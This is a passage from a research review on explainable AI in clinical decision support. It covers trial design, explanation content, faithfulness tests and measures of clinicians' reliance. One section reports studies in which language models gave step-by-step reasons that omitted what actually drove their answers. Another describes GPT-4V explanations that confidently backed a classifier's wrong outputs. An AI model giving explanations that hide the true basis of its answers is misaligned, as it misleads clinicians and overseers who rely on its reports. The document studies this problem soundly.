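- A prediction that a patient will deteriorate next week cannot be checked today. The doctor can check that his blood pressure really is low, but this doesn't tell her whether the prediction is right.

Sometimes the best check has nothing to do with an explanation, like the Copenhagen dispatchers' question about breathing.

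Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the doctor verify the output. If software reports a fracture and marks the right rib, the mark is useful even if something else in the image drove the output. That seems correct for the patient being treated. The mark is less helpful to a doctor who wants to report a fault that affects other patients, because she needs to know what drove the output. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what a system is good at.

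### A hopeless task or poor explanations

These results may mean that explanations cannot expose errors in practice, perhaps because people treat the presence of reasons as a sign of competence and stop checking. The result for the public fits this reading best, since the most readable explanation did the most harm. Jabbour and colleagues' result also fits, since their heat maps showed the fault directly but hardly helped.

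The other reading is that the explanations were poor. Many were heat maps, which highlight an area without showing what the software found there, and the Oxford clinicians had never used them to analyse images before. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found few studies with a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map came with it, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. The criticism also partly applies to explanations in words. GPT-4V was used to support the classifier's answer and was never asked for the evidence against it, and Xu and colleagues admit that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

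Explanations that name visible features did better in one study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025), where they significantly raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, by 2.8 points over the same kind of advice without explanations. But that figure combines right and wrong advice, and in the earlier experiment with a similar system, the explanations did not reduce clinicians' agreement with wrong diagnoses.

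The second reading is hard to refute, since someone can always propose a better explanation, but it seems partly right. No experiment described here gave clinicians an explanation designed for checking the answer, one that named the finding, marked its location and showed the best contrary evidence. The first reading is more plausible for predictions about the future, because no explanation could let the doctor check the answer itself. On either reading, a hospital has no good grounds for counting on the explanations it can buy now to help clinicians catch errors.

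### A trial that could decide between them

A trial could separate the two readings by assigning clinicians at random to four groups:

1. no AI
2. the AI's advice with a tested probability that it is right
3. the same, with a heat map
4. the same, with a named finding, its location and the strongest evidence against the advice

The first group would show how often clinicians make the same mistakes unaided. Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures combined these mistakes with those caused by following wrong advice. The second group needs the probability because an explanation might otherwise help only by hinting at the software's confidence. The researchers should test a certified product on cases where it made real errors, and use the same errors for every group. The main result would be how often each group follows wrong advice. The researchers would also have to count how often each group rejects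 correct advice, because a group that rejected everything would catch every error.

Such a trial needs a lot of wrong advice. Suppose clinicians follow 30% of it without an explanation, as the radiologists roughly did, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements of wrong advice in each group is about

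7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The radiology trial had 92 judgements of wrong advice in its step-by-step group. Xu and colleagues had around 96 per explanation from their primary care physicians. If the software is wrong in one case in ten, each group would need 2,900 judgements to include 290 of wrong advice. A trial would need even more in practice, because judgements by the same clinician or about the same patient tend to be alike.

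It would be better to keep errors rare for each clinician and recruit more clinicians than to save effort by making half of the advice wrong. Clinicians would soon notice so many errors and start doubting all the advice, which they wouldn't do with a good product. If each clinician read 40 cases, four of them with wrong advice, 73 clinicians per group would supply the 290 readings with wrong advice, and perhaps twice as many clinicians would allow for the overlap. Each clinician's four errors should come from a large pool, say 60 different patients, so that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual images.

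The timing of the advice also matters. Xu and colleagues found that, among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. They recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, but the radiologists in Brescia preferred to see the score early. A trial should use the order the hospital plans to use, or test both.

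Running the trial on two tasks would also test Fok and Weld's theory. One task could be finding fractures, where a clinician can check the marked spot, and the other could be predicting which patients will deteriorate. If explanations help only when clinicians can check them, the fourth group should follow wrong advice less often than the second on fractures but not on deterioration. If explanations can't help clinicians notice wrong advice, the fourth group should do no better than the second on either task.

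## What a brief explanation should contain

Researchers have mostly tested charts rather than explanations designed to help clinicians check the advice. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 studies of how people evaluated explanations of clinical decision support. Over 80% of the studies used general-purpose post hoc methods such as SHAP, usually with small groups of clinicians. Their results and some interviews with clinicians still help show what to put in a short explanation.

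### Adding a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) comes closest to testing the wording of explanations. Its participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read a description of each patient, made a decision, and decided again after seeing a system's advice. Each participant got the advice in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and an interpretation in clinical terms. The order of the forms varied, so practice is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

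| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Usability score out of 100, everyone | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Across all 63 participants, the average weight of advice was about 0.5 for the result alone, 0.6 with SHAP values and 0.7 with both SHAP values and the interpretation. Faculty, the most senior group, changed most. The average rose from 0.43 to 0.83 among emergency doctors, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 among doctors in surgical departments, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra text did not make the system seem more complicated, as participants rated all three forms at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 for unnecessary complexity.

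Clinicians who saw the interpretation always saw the SHAP values too, so the experiment cannot show whether they needed both. A more influential explanation is also not always a better one, as GPT-4V's explanations showed when the classifier was wrong. The result supports putting findings in clinical terms, but this may not lead clinicians to examine them more critically.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

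Ten clinicians in Pavia also preferred the simplest explanation they saw, a SHAP chart. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed them the records of COVID-19 patients and predictions of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. An opaque model's prediction came with the SHAP chart and with an explanation from AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree to artificial patients who resemble the real one. The clinicians also saw the output of a Bayesian network, an inherently interpretable model. No two clinicians who rated the explanations for the same patients reached even moderate agreement, so a hospital should not expect one format to suit everyone.

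Their preference is also poor evidence that SHAP helped them judge the predictions. Each clinician saw five predictions that matched what the hospital had done with the patient and five that did not. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of all ten, so they must have accepted at least 72% of those that did not match. Some of those predictions may have been defensible, since the hospital had made its decisions during the pandemic. The matching predictions also came first, which may have made the clinicians less suspicious of the rest.

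An explanation can be too simple even for busy doctors. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 German cardiovascular professionals to compare three explanations of the same prediction about a heart failure patient. Most preferred the SHAP chart because they could take it in quickly. They considered Anchors too superficial. An anchor is a short rule, such as "if these two lab values are high, the risk is high", that nearly always holds whatever the patient's other values are.

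The professionals also valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions. Haas and colleagues advise caution because a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient.

*Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports a similar complaint from interviews with 11 clinicians in the Netherlands. The interviews suggested that the simplicity of feature scores, which researchers often praise, can make the scores hard to believe. The clinicians also wanted background on the model, which no chart about a single patient contains.

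### Words, charts and missing findings

Format may matter as much as content. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a formula that estimates a patient's cancer risk. Members of the public and medical students saw a SHAP chart and two explanations made with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, one as a chart and the other as a list of sentences. Occlusion-1 changes one feature at a time to a healthy baseline value and records how much the prediction changes.

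People said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more than the SHAP chart, but when the researchers compared each format separately, only the sentences did better. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often the critical factor. They did not test SHAP explanations written as sentences, which might have done as well as the Occlusion-1 sentences.

The choice of method still affects what a doctor can do with the explanation. One of the study's imaginary patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. The table shows that risk minus each Occlusion-1 figure.

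| Feature changed to its baseline | Fall in percentage points | Predicted risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age (40 instead of 65) | 28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | 17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | 11.3 | 20.6% |

British guidelines use a 3% risk threshold for referring a patient with suspected cancer. If her GP asks again and learns that she swallows normally, her predicted risk falls below 3%. Removing any other single symptom would not do this. The SHAP chart also ranked difficulty swallowing first, but the percentage it gave, like the 17.5 points in the fever example, did not show how far the prediction would fall without that symptom.

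In the Occlusion-1 sentences, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%", which a reader could easily mistake for a relative increase of about a third. The drops in predicted risk from removing each feature also add up to more than 100 percentage points, because the features reinforce one another. A clearer sentence would be "Without difficulty swallowing, the predicted risk would be 1%."

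### What intensive care clinicians used

*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports what ten clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital wanted from a new AI tool they imagined using. The six from intensive care imagined an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The four from the emergency department imagined a high-risk score for a child who seemed well. The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven the output, mainly so that they could compare it with their own judgement and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what information it had lacked.

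Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that an explanation should leave out facts that would not affect what the clinician does next. For example, they would leave out the patient's age if patients of every age would get the same follow-up. Omitting such facts is sensible in an emergency but can mislead elsewhere. In the QCancer example, omitting age would make the doctor attribute too much of the patient's risk to her symptoms.

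Treatment advice often has several parts, and clinicians may accept only some of them. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive care clinicians choosing treatments for four past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended how much fluid to give and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when a SHAP chart accompanied the recommendation than when they saw the recommendation alone, but explanations did not make them follow the AI more often. Some clinicians "negotiated", for instance by accepting one part of the recommendation and adjusting or delaying another.

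A clinician who agreed with the model about the fluids but not the vasopressors needed a separate reason for each. The SHAP chart could not have helped much with that. The model sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each group, and the chart explained only why the patient belonged in her group.

### Six items for the screen

These studies suggest six candidates for a brief explanation. The table shows how each might read for a mole flagged by the hypothetical melanoma classifier, assuming a doctor reads about four words a second.

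| Item | Wording | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice | Melanoma suspected | 2 | 0.5 |
| Two or three findings for it | Irregular dots and a blue-whitish veil at the marked edge | 10 | 2.5 |
| The main finding against it | No streaks | 2 | 0.5 |
| The chance that it is right | About 1 in 5 such flags is melanoma | 8 | 2 |
| Whether the patient is outside the tested population | Not tested on nails or darker skin | 7 | 2 |
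| A link to more detail | More | 1 | Under 0.5, unless she opens it |

The whole text takes 7 or 8 seconds to read, or about half an hour for the clinic's 235 flagged lesions. Checking the marked edge takes extra time.

**The advice** tells the doctor which decision is in question, here whether to remove the mole. It should state a suspicion, not an order, because the classifier does not account for how the patient feels about surgery. If the software recommends two treatments, each needs its own line and reasons.

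**The findings for the advice** help the clinician decide whether to accept this particular flag. Both the blood product experiment and the Toronto interviews support including them, which is the best support for any of the six items. Two or three findings is a compromise between the Anchors that the German clinicians found superficial and a list too long to use, but no study has shown that it is the right number.

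The findings also need to be specific. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in Xu and colleagues' study often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. A doctor can check whether "a blue-whitish veil at the marked edge" is right by looking at the edge, whereas "suspicious features" would fit almost any flagged mole.

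**The main finding against the advice** helps the clinician decide whether to look again before acting. It takes half a second but has the weakest support, because none of these comparisons tested it separately. The support comes from examples such as exAID's mislabelled melanoma.

The main finding against a diagnosis should also meet a minimum strength to be included. In the QCancer example, only the patient's body mass index lowered the risk, by about two points. Presenting that as the main finding against cancer would make the evidence look more balanced than it was. "No strong finding against" would be more accurate. Even "no streaks" is only mildly reassuring, since a melanoma can lack them.

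**The chance that the advice is right** helps a clinician decide how urgently to act and how much other evidence she needs. The Toronto clinicians saw a certainty score as a kind of explanation in itself. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, who wanted performance figures that relate to clinical decisions. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance of missed cases and false alarms for a particular question.

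A doctor can combine a figure like 1 in 5 with facts the software does not have. Suppose half of the patients with flagged melanomas say that the mole has changed recently, compared with one in ten of those with harmless flagged moles (the numbers are invented). That leaves 22.5 of the clinic's 45 flagged melanomas and 19 of its 190 false alarms. If this patient says her mole has changed, the chance of melanoma rises from 19% to about 54%.

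However, she must not count the same evidence twice. If "such flags" means flags with the same dots and veil, the figure already includes those findings. If it means all flags, a clear veil may be a reason to estimate a higher probability than the figure. The hospital should establish which flags the figure covers and use a figure that fits its own patients.

**The warning about the tested population** helps the clinician decide whether to use the advice at all. Mingels and colleagues found that most of the clinicians and experts considered it central to compare a patient with the people in the training data. The participants also expected clinicians to skip or forget disclaimers, and some worried about "pop-up tiredness". If the software has the mole's location and the patient's skin type, it should show a warning only when one applies, such as "This lesion is on a nail. Nobody has tested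 the software on nails." Otherwise, the general warning has to stay on every screen.

Some of the AI experts wanted to go further and block predictions outside the tested range. The clinicians disagreed about this. One said the clinician should decide, because some people in their sixties function like someone over 70 or 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. This argument is good when a patient is two years over an age limit, but weak for nails if the software was never tested on them. In that case, the software could hide its result until the doctor chooses to see it.

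**The link** is for a doctor who has time or disagrees with the advice. Haas et al. and Mingels et al. both recommend a quick overview first, with more detail for anyone who wants it. But one of the Dutch clinicians said people would not look at references much, so designers should not put anything behind the link that could change an ordinary decision.

### The same flag as a score, an explanation and a table

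Suppose the classifier gives this mole a score of 0.81 and flags everything above 0.5 (all the figures in this example are invented). The simplest display would be "Melanoma: 0.81". A doctor could read it in a second, but could easily take it to mean an 81% chance of melanoma. That reading may be wrong unless the developers have checked the scores against real diagnoses. The score also doesn't indicate what she should look for on the skin.

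At the other extreme, the software could show everything that moved the score from its average of 0.42:

| Feature | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Blue-whitish veil | +0.21 |
| Irregular dots and globules | +0.17 |
| Atypical pigment network | +0.05 |
| Age | +0.03 |
| Diameter | +0.02 |
| Body site | +0.01 |
| No streaks | −0.06 |
| Regular dots and globules | −0.03 |
| Typical pigment network | −0.01 |

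The rows of this table contain 31 words and numbers, about as many as the brief explanation, so its main disadvantage is its content rather than its length. Four of the nine rows describe features that changed the score by 0.03 or less and are of no use to her, and a fifth gives the diameter, which she can measure herself. The table does not mark where the veil is, and it omits the chance of melanoma and the warning about nails and darker skin. It would be more useful to a developer or auditor who wanted to know whether body site had too much influence.

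The brief explanation reads:

> Melanoma suspected. Irregular dots and a blue-whitish veil at the marked edge; no streaks. About 1 in 5 such flags is melanoma. Not tested on nails or darker skin. More

The doctor looks at the marked edge. If she sees the veil and the dots, she has checked the reasons for the flag, though not the diagnosis. If the "veil" is glare from the lens, she has a specific reason to doubt the flag.

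She would then want to know whether the dots alone would have been enough, but she can't tell from the brief explanation or the table. She can't subtract 0.21 from 0.81 to find out, because the veil and the dots may reinforce each other. The software should therefore run the image again without the veil, as Occlusion-1 does with a patient's symptoms. If the flag depends on that one finding, the screen should add "Without the veil, no flag." Removing a veil from an image realistically is harder than changing an answer from yes to no, so developers would have to show that the edited image is a fair test.

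### What belongs on a standing information sheet

Most of what clinicians want to know about a system is the same for every patient, so repeating it on every screen would waste their time. Developers already have several formats for this system-level information. Mingels and colleagues showed their participants three of them, filled in for the same model:

- A Model Card is a one- or two-page record of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. Google introduced the idea, mainly for communication between developers.
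- Model Facts adapts that idea for clinicians and borrows from the fact boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks. It covers when to use the model and when not to.
- TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for reporting prediction models in scientific papers.

The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least. But Model Facts lacked some information that the TRIPOD-AI example had, including how many patients' data the developers had used, which patients they had excluded and how common each type of patient was. One clinician said the mix of patients matters because, if all of them had cancer at one stage of spread to the lymph nodes, she would want to know whether the model also suited patients at the next stage. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have influenced their preferences.

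A clear statement of the intended use could also prevent mistakes. Mingels and colleagues describe a Dutch tool, INFLUENCE, that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment meant to cure it. Researchers in one study used it to guide the choice of that treatment and got inadequate recommendations.

For the mole classifier, the sheet might answer these questions:

| Question | Example of an answer |
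|---|---|
| What is it for? | Helping a doctor decide which moles need further examination, and nothing else |
| Whom did the developers test it on? | The number of patients, their countries, ages and skin types, and the body sites included |
| How often is it wrong here? | Of 1,000 lesions, it misses 5 of the 50 melanomas and flags 190 harmless lesions |
| What does it not use? | Earlier photographs, family history, or what the patient says about changes |
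| Is it up to date? | The current version, the date of the last local check, and whom to tell about a fault |

Clinicians' requests are a good starting point for such a sheet, but designers should not simply copy them. One of the Dutch clinicians wanted to know how many patients were in the model to estimate how good it was. A large training set does not guarantee that a model works well, and its results on new patients are a better measure. Mingels and colleagues acknowledge that many of the clinicians seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which is partly why they also interviewed experts. However, the experts who build models often do not know enough medicine to say which limits matter, so both groups should help write the sheet.

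Doctors should be able to open the sheet from the link on the screen, but they also need to learn its main points before they start using the system. One clinician suggested a presentation on the day doctors first get access to the model, so that they would remember more.

### Emergencies, routine scans and disagreements

In an emergency, the screen should show only the warning, the change that caused it and the next thing to check. For the Toronto scenario, it might read "Cardiac arrest risk high. Heart rate fell from 120 to 50 in ten minutes. Check the pulse." This takes about four seconds to read. Intensive care clinicians were interested in how a patient's condition had changed, which a list of current values does not show. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that counterfactuals and similar past patients would overload clinicians when they have very little time to act.

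The other items still matter, but clinicians have to deal with them before an alarm sounds. Staff can learn in training how often the alarm is false, and the hospital can set the software to sound it only above a chosen level of certainty, as some of the Toronto clinicians suggested. Someone can also decide at admission whether the system suits the patient, because a nurse has no time to compare a collapsing patient with the training data.

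Most routine scans are negative, and a normal result has nothing to mark. If the mole classifier showed a full explanation for each of the 765 lesions it does not flag, the clinic's doctors would spend about an hour and a half reading them. "No melanoma suspected" is usually enough, with a warning if the picture is poor or the patient is outside the tested population. The sheet can add that about 1 in 150 unflagged lesions is a melanoma. If a lesion was only just below the threshold for a flag, the doctor should also see the strongest finding in favour of melanoma.

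**When the doctor and the software disagree**, more detail is useful to her. Suppose she thinks a mole is harmless and the software flags it. The screen could add a close-up of the marked edge, a list of relevant facts the software did not have, and, for each finding, what the software would have advised without it. The screen can show this detail automatically only if she records her own opinion first. Otherwise she has to open it herself.

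The extra detail should be things she can check, because she might abandon a correct opinion after reading a fluent argument. HospiMedica also reports that the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image contained unusual features or unrelated artefacts. She therefore has more reason to trust her own eyes if there is a hair or a patch of glare at the marked edge, and more reason to trust the software if the picture is clean and the signs are faint.

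Sometimes the veil will be real and she will still think the mole is harmless. More explanation is unlikely to settle that disagreement, and she would do better to ask a colleague or remove the mole and send it to a laboratory.

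## How to judge whether an explanation is adequate in practice

Before a hospital can judge whether an explanation is adequate, it has to choose a standard, because an explanation can meet one standard and fail another. The hospital could require the explanation to satisfy clinicians, be faithful to the model, improve clinicians' decisions, or help clinicians justify their decisions to a patient, a colleague or a court.

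### An ink mark beside a mole

Surgeons often draw on the skin next to a mole they plan to remove. Winkler and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) tested how this ink affected a melanoma classifier that already had European approval as a medical device. The classifier correctly left 84.1% of harmless moles unflagged without ink, but only 45.8% when the researchers photographed the same moles with ink beside them.

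Suppose such a classifier flags a harmless mole mainly because of the ink, and the mole also happens to have a few irregular dots. Here is how two possible explanations would do:

| Standard | "Irregular dots" | "Ink mark at the edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Probably high, because the sign is familiar | Probably low, because ink is not a sign of disease |
| Faithfulness | Low | High |
| Decision | The doctor may remove a harmless mole | She can disregard the flag |
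| Justification | She can point to real dots on the skin | She can record why she disregarded the flag |

If the mole had been a melanoma, "irregular dots" would have been just as unfaithful but would have led her to the right decision. One good outcome is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A display can also improve decisions without giving the doctor anything to cite. Telling her to look at every flagged mole for ten more seconds might help her catch some mistakes, but it gives her no reason for removing a particular mole.

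Decision quality matters most for the current patient, and faithfulness matters most for later patients, whose results the same ink could affect. Clinicians' satisfaction matters mainly because they tend to ignore displays they dislike.

### Rating scales

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) introduced the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. It is a ten-item questionnaire modelled on a common test of software usability. They use "causability" to mean how well an explanation helps an expert understand causes. Clinicians rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with each item, such as that the explanations helped them understand causality, that they could change the level of detail, or that they found no inconsistencies. The score is the total divided by 50, so it runs from 0.2 to 1.

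A high total can hide a serious failure. A doctor who fully agreed with nine statements but strongly disagreed that the explanations helped her understand causality would still give a score of 0.92. Her answers also reflect only what she noticed. A doctor who never compares two explanations won't notice inconsistencies between them, and the explanation "irregular dots" would probably score well.

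*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) includes a scale for measuring users' satisfaction with an explanation. Users rate, among other things, whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it seems complete. They can judge the level of detail, but an explanation that omits the most important factor can seem complete to anyone who doesn't know about that factor. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using the scale alongside other measures, such as tests of users' understanding and performance.

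Ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give lower ratings. A hospital that picks the highest-rated display might therefore be picking the one that people check least.

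### Changing the inputs an explanation names

To test faithfulness, researchers change the inputs. If a finding drove the output, removing the finding should usually change the output. They can also do the opposite, keeping only the named finding and checking whether the output stays the same. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) define a measure for each test in *ERASER*:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the output for the full case minus the output without the named inputs. A large value is good.
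- **Sufficiency** is the output for the full case minus the output with only the named inputs. A small value is good.

The hospital program that predicts a 40% risk for a patient with fever and low blood pressure shows why both tests are necessary. Suppose the explanation names only the fever. The result depends on what the program predicts for a patient with just one of the two factors:

| Predicted risk with one factor | Fall when fever is absent | Shortfall with fever alone |
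|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the prediction depends on the fever, but the fever alone cannot produce it. In the second row, either the fever or the low blood pressure is enough on its own. If a hospital removed only the fever in the second row, the prediction would stay the same, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the fever had no influence. Hospitals should therefore also remove findings in combination.

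When part of an image is altered, a network may react to the alteration itself, such as a black square over a veil. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by removing the supposedly important pixels and retraining the network. Several popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. But retraining produces a different network, so this tests an explanation method in general, and a hospital cannot retrain a certified product. Winkler and colleagues' approach is more practical, because a clinic can photograph the same mole with and without ink, or under two lamps.

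Even a perfect result would show only that the explanation reports what drove the output. Clinicians might still be unable to use it.

### The Clinical XAI Guidelines

*Guidelines and evaluation of clinical explainable AI in medical image analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes five criteria. Developers should first choose a form of explanation that clinicians can understand and that is relevant to clinical practice. They should then choose a method that is truthful, fast enough to use and "informatively plausible". An explanation meets the last criterion if how plausible it seems to a clinician helps her judge whether the AI's advice is right.

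An adequate explanation must do more than seem plausible. One that always looks convincing is inadequate, because it looks just as convincing when the software is wrong.

Jin and colleagues tested 16 common heat map methods on two medical imaging tasks and judged all of them unfit for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. The guidelines are a good way to reject methods early. Passing them would not prove that a method improves decisions, since a busy clinician may overlook an oddity that is obvious when researchers compare heat maps with the correct regions.

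### Reasons written by language models

Researchers can test a language model's written reasons in much the same way, by changing something in the question and checking whether the reasons mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). This made the models favour (A) on the new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models gave step-by-step reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

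Later models trained to reason at length did better but still not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may be out of date.

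In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed individual facts in medical questions, measured how much each change affected a model's answers, and compared these effects with the reasons in its explanations. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered. A hospital could run the same test by changing a patient's ward, sex or insurance in a set of old records. If the advice changes and the written reasons never mention the altered fact, they omit something important.

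The problem is worse when one model explains another's output, as GPT-4V did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's internal workings, so even an honest explanation could only have suggested what might support the classifier's answer.

A doctor can still check written reasons against the patient, but might not. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

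### What studies measure

Researchers have rarely tested explanations against all four standards. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from working AI models. Most participants had medical training.

| What the researchers looked at | Studies out of 82 |
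|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | About 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Completeness, or correctness about the model's reasoning | 3 |
| Reliance | 2 |

Even the figure for understanding is limited evidence, because 17 of the 33 studies measured it only by asking people how well they understood. The studies were also small. They had 34.5 participants on average, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer.

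The count for reliance is a little too low because the reviewers define reliance as willingness to hand control to the machine. They list changes of mind separately under "explanation power", the ability of an explanation to make people accept a prediction. Ten studies measured explanation power by recording how far people changed their answers or how often they agreed with the system. Like the weight of advice, these measures don't show whether people were right to change their minds.

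### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A better approach is to count separately what clinicians do with right and wrong advice when it contradicts their own judgement. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) introduced two measures for this:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of a clinician's errors that she corrects after right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of her correct first judgements that she keeps against wrong advice.

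Both require the clinician to record a judgement before she sees the software's advice. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether she followed the advice or already agreed with it.

Suppose a hospital shows two similar groups of clinicians the same cases, one group with explanations and one without. In each group, 40 first judgements are wrong where the advice is right, and 20 are right where the advice is wrong. (All these numbers are invented.)

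| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by right advice | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Correct judgements kept against wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Cases that end correctly | 38 of 60 | 41 of 60 |

With explanations, clinicians reach the correct decision in three more cases, but they resist wrong advice less often. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this second effect. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns against confusing how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are.

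The gain also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. If the clinician is wrong and the software right in *n* cases, and the clinician is right and the software wrong in *m* cases, explanations change the number of correct decisions by 0.15*n* − 0.15*m*. With 40 and 20 cases, that is a gain of 3. If a new camera made the software worse and reversed those numbers, the same explanations would cause a loss of 3. The harm caused by each error matters too. If the six extra corrections in the first example spared patients a needless excision but the three extra mistakes were missed melanomas, most people would want the explanations removed.

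Real experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their errors after right advice than people who saw feature-based explanations. They also kept fewer of their correct judgements than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the drop in correct judgements kept could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cautions against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

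The two measures leave out cases where the clinician and the software start with the same wrong answer, although a persuasive explanation could stop her from reconsidering it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more generally that the usual idea of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. Suppose the software is right in 90% of its disagreements with a clinician, and she can't tell which 90%. Her best policy is to follow it every time, but her relative self-reliance would then be zero. A low figure may therefore mean that she couldn't spot the wrong advice, rather than that she was careless.

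Few studies have applied these measures to experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies from various fields that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, but 20 of the 22 recruited novices.

### A prediction graph for nine infants

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of a Norwegian team developing software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists usually cannot diagnose it confidently until a child is one or two years old, so an earlier warning would be valuable. Three clinicians tried the software on nine infants. To protect the infants' care, the team showed the clinicians each prediction only after they had decided what to do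 next.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, but the clinicians could not say. So the team gave them predictions with no explanation and waited for questions. The first infant's predicted risk was 1%, which matched the clinicians' view, and they showed little interest. The second infant's was also 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, whom the paper calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

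The developers also watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement among themselves about an infant. One replayed a ten-second clip, pointing at the screen, until the other two saw what she meant. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the predicted risk in each five-second stretch of the video, so that clinicians could replay the worrying parts. With the third infant, the graph led the clinicians to the last 30 seconds, where they noticed a clenched fist. They knew this could be a sign of cerebral palsy but was usually a coincidence without other signs.

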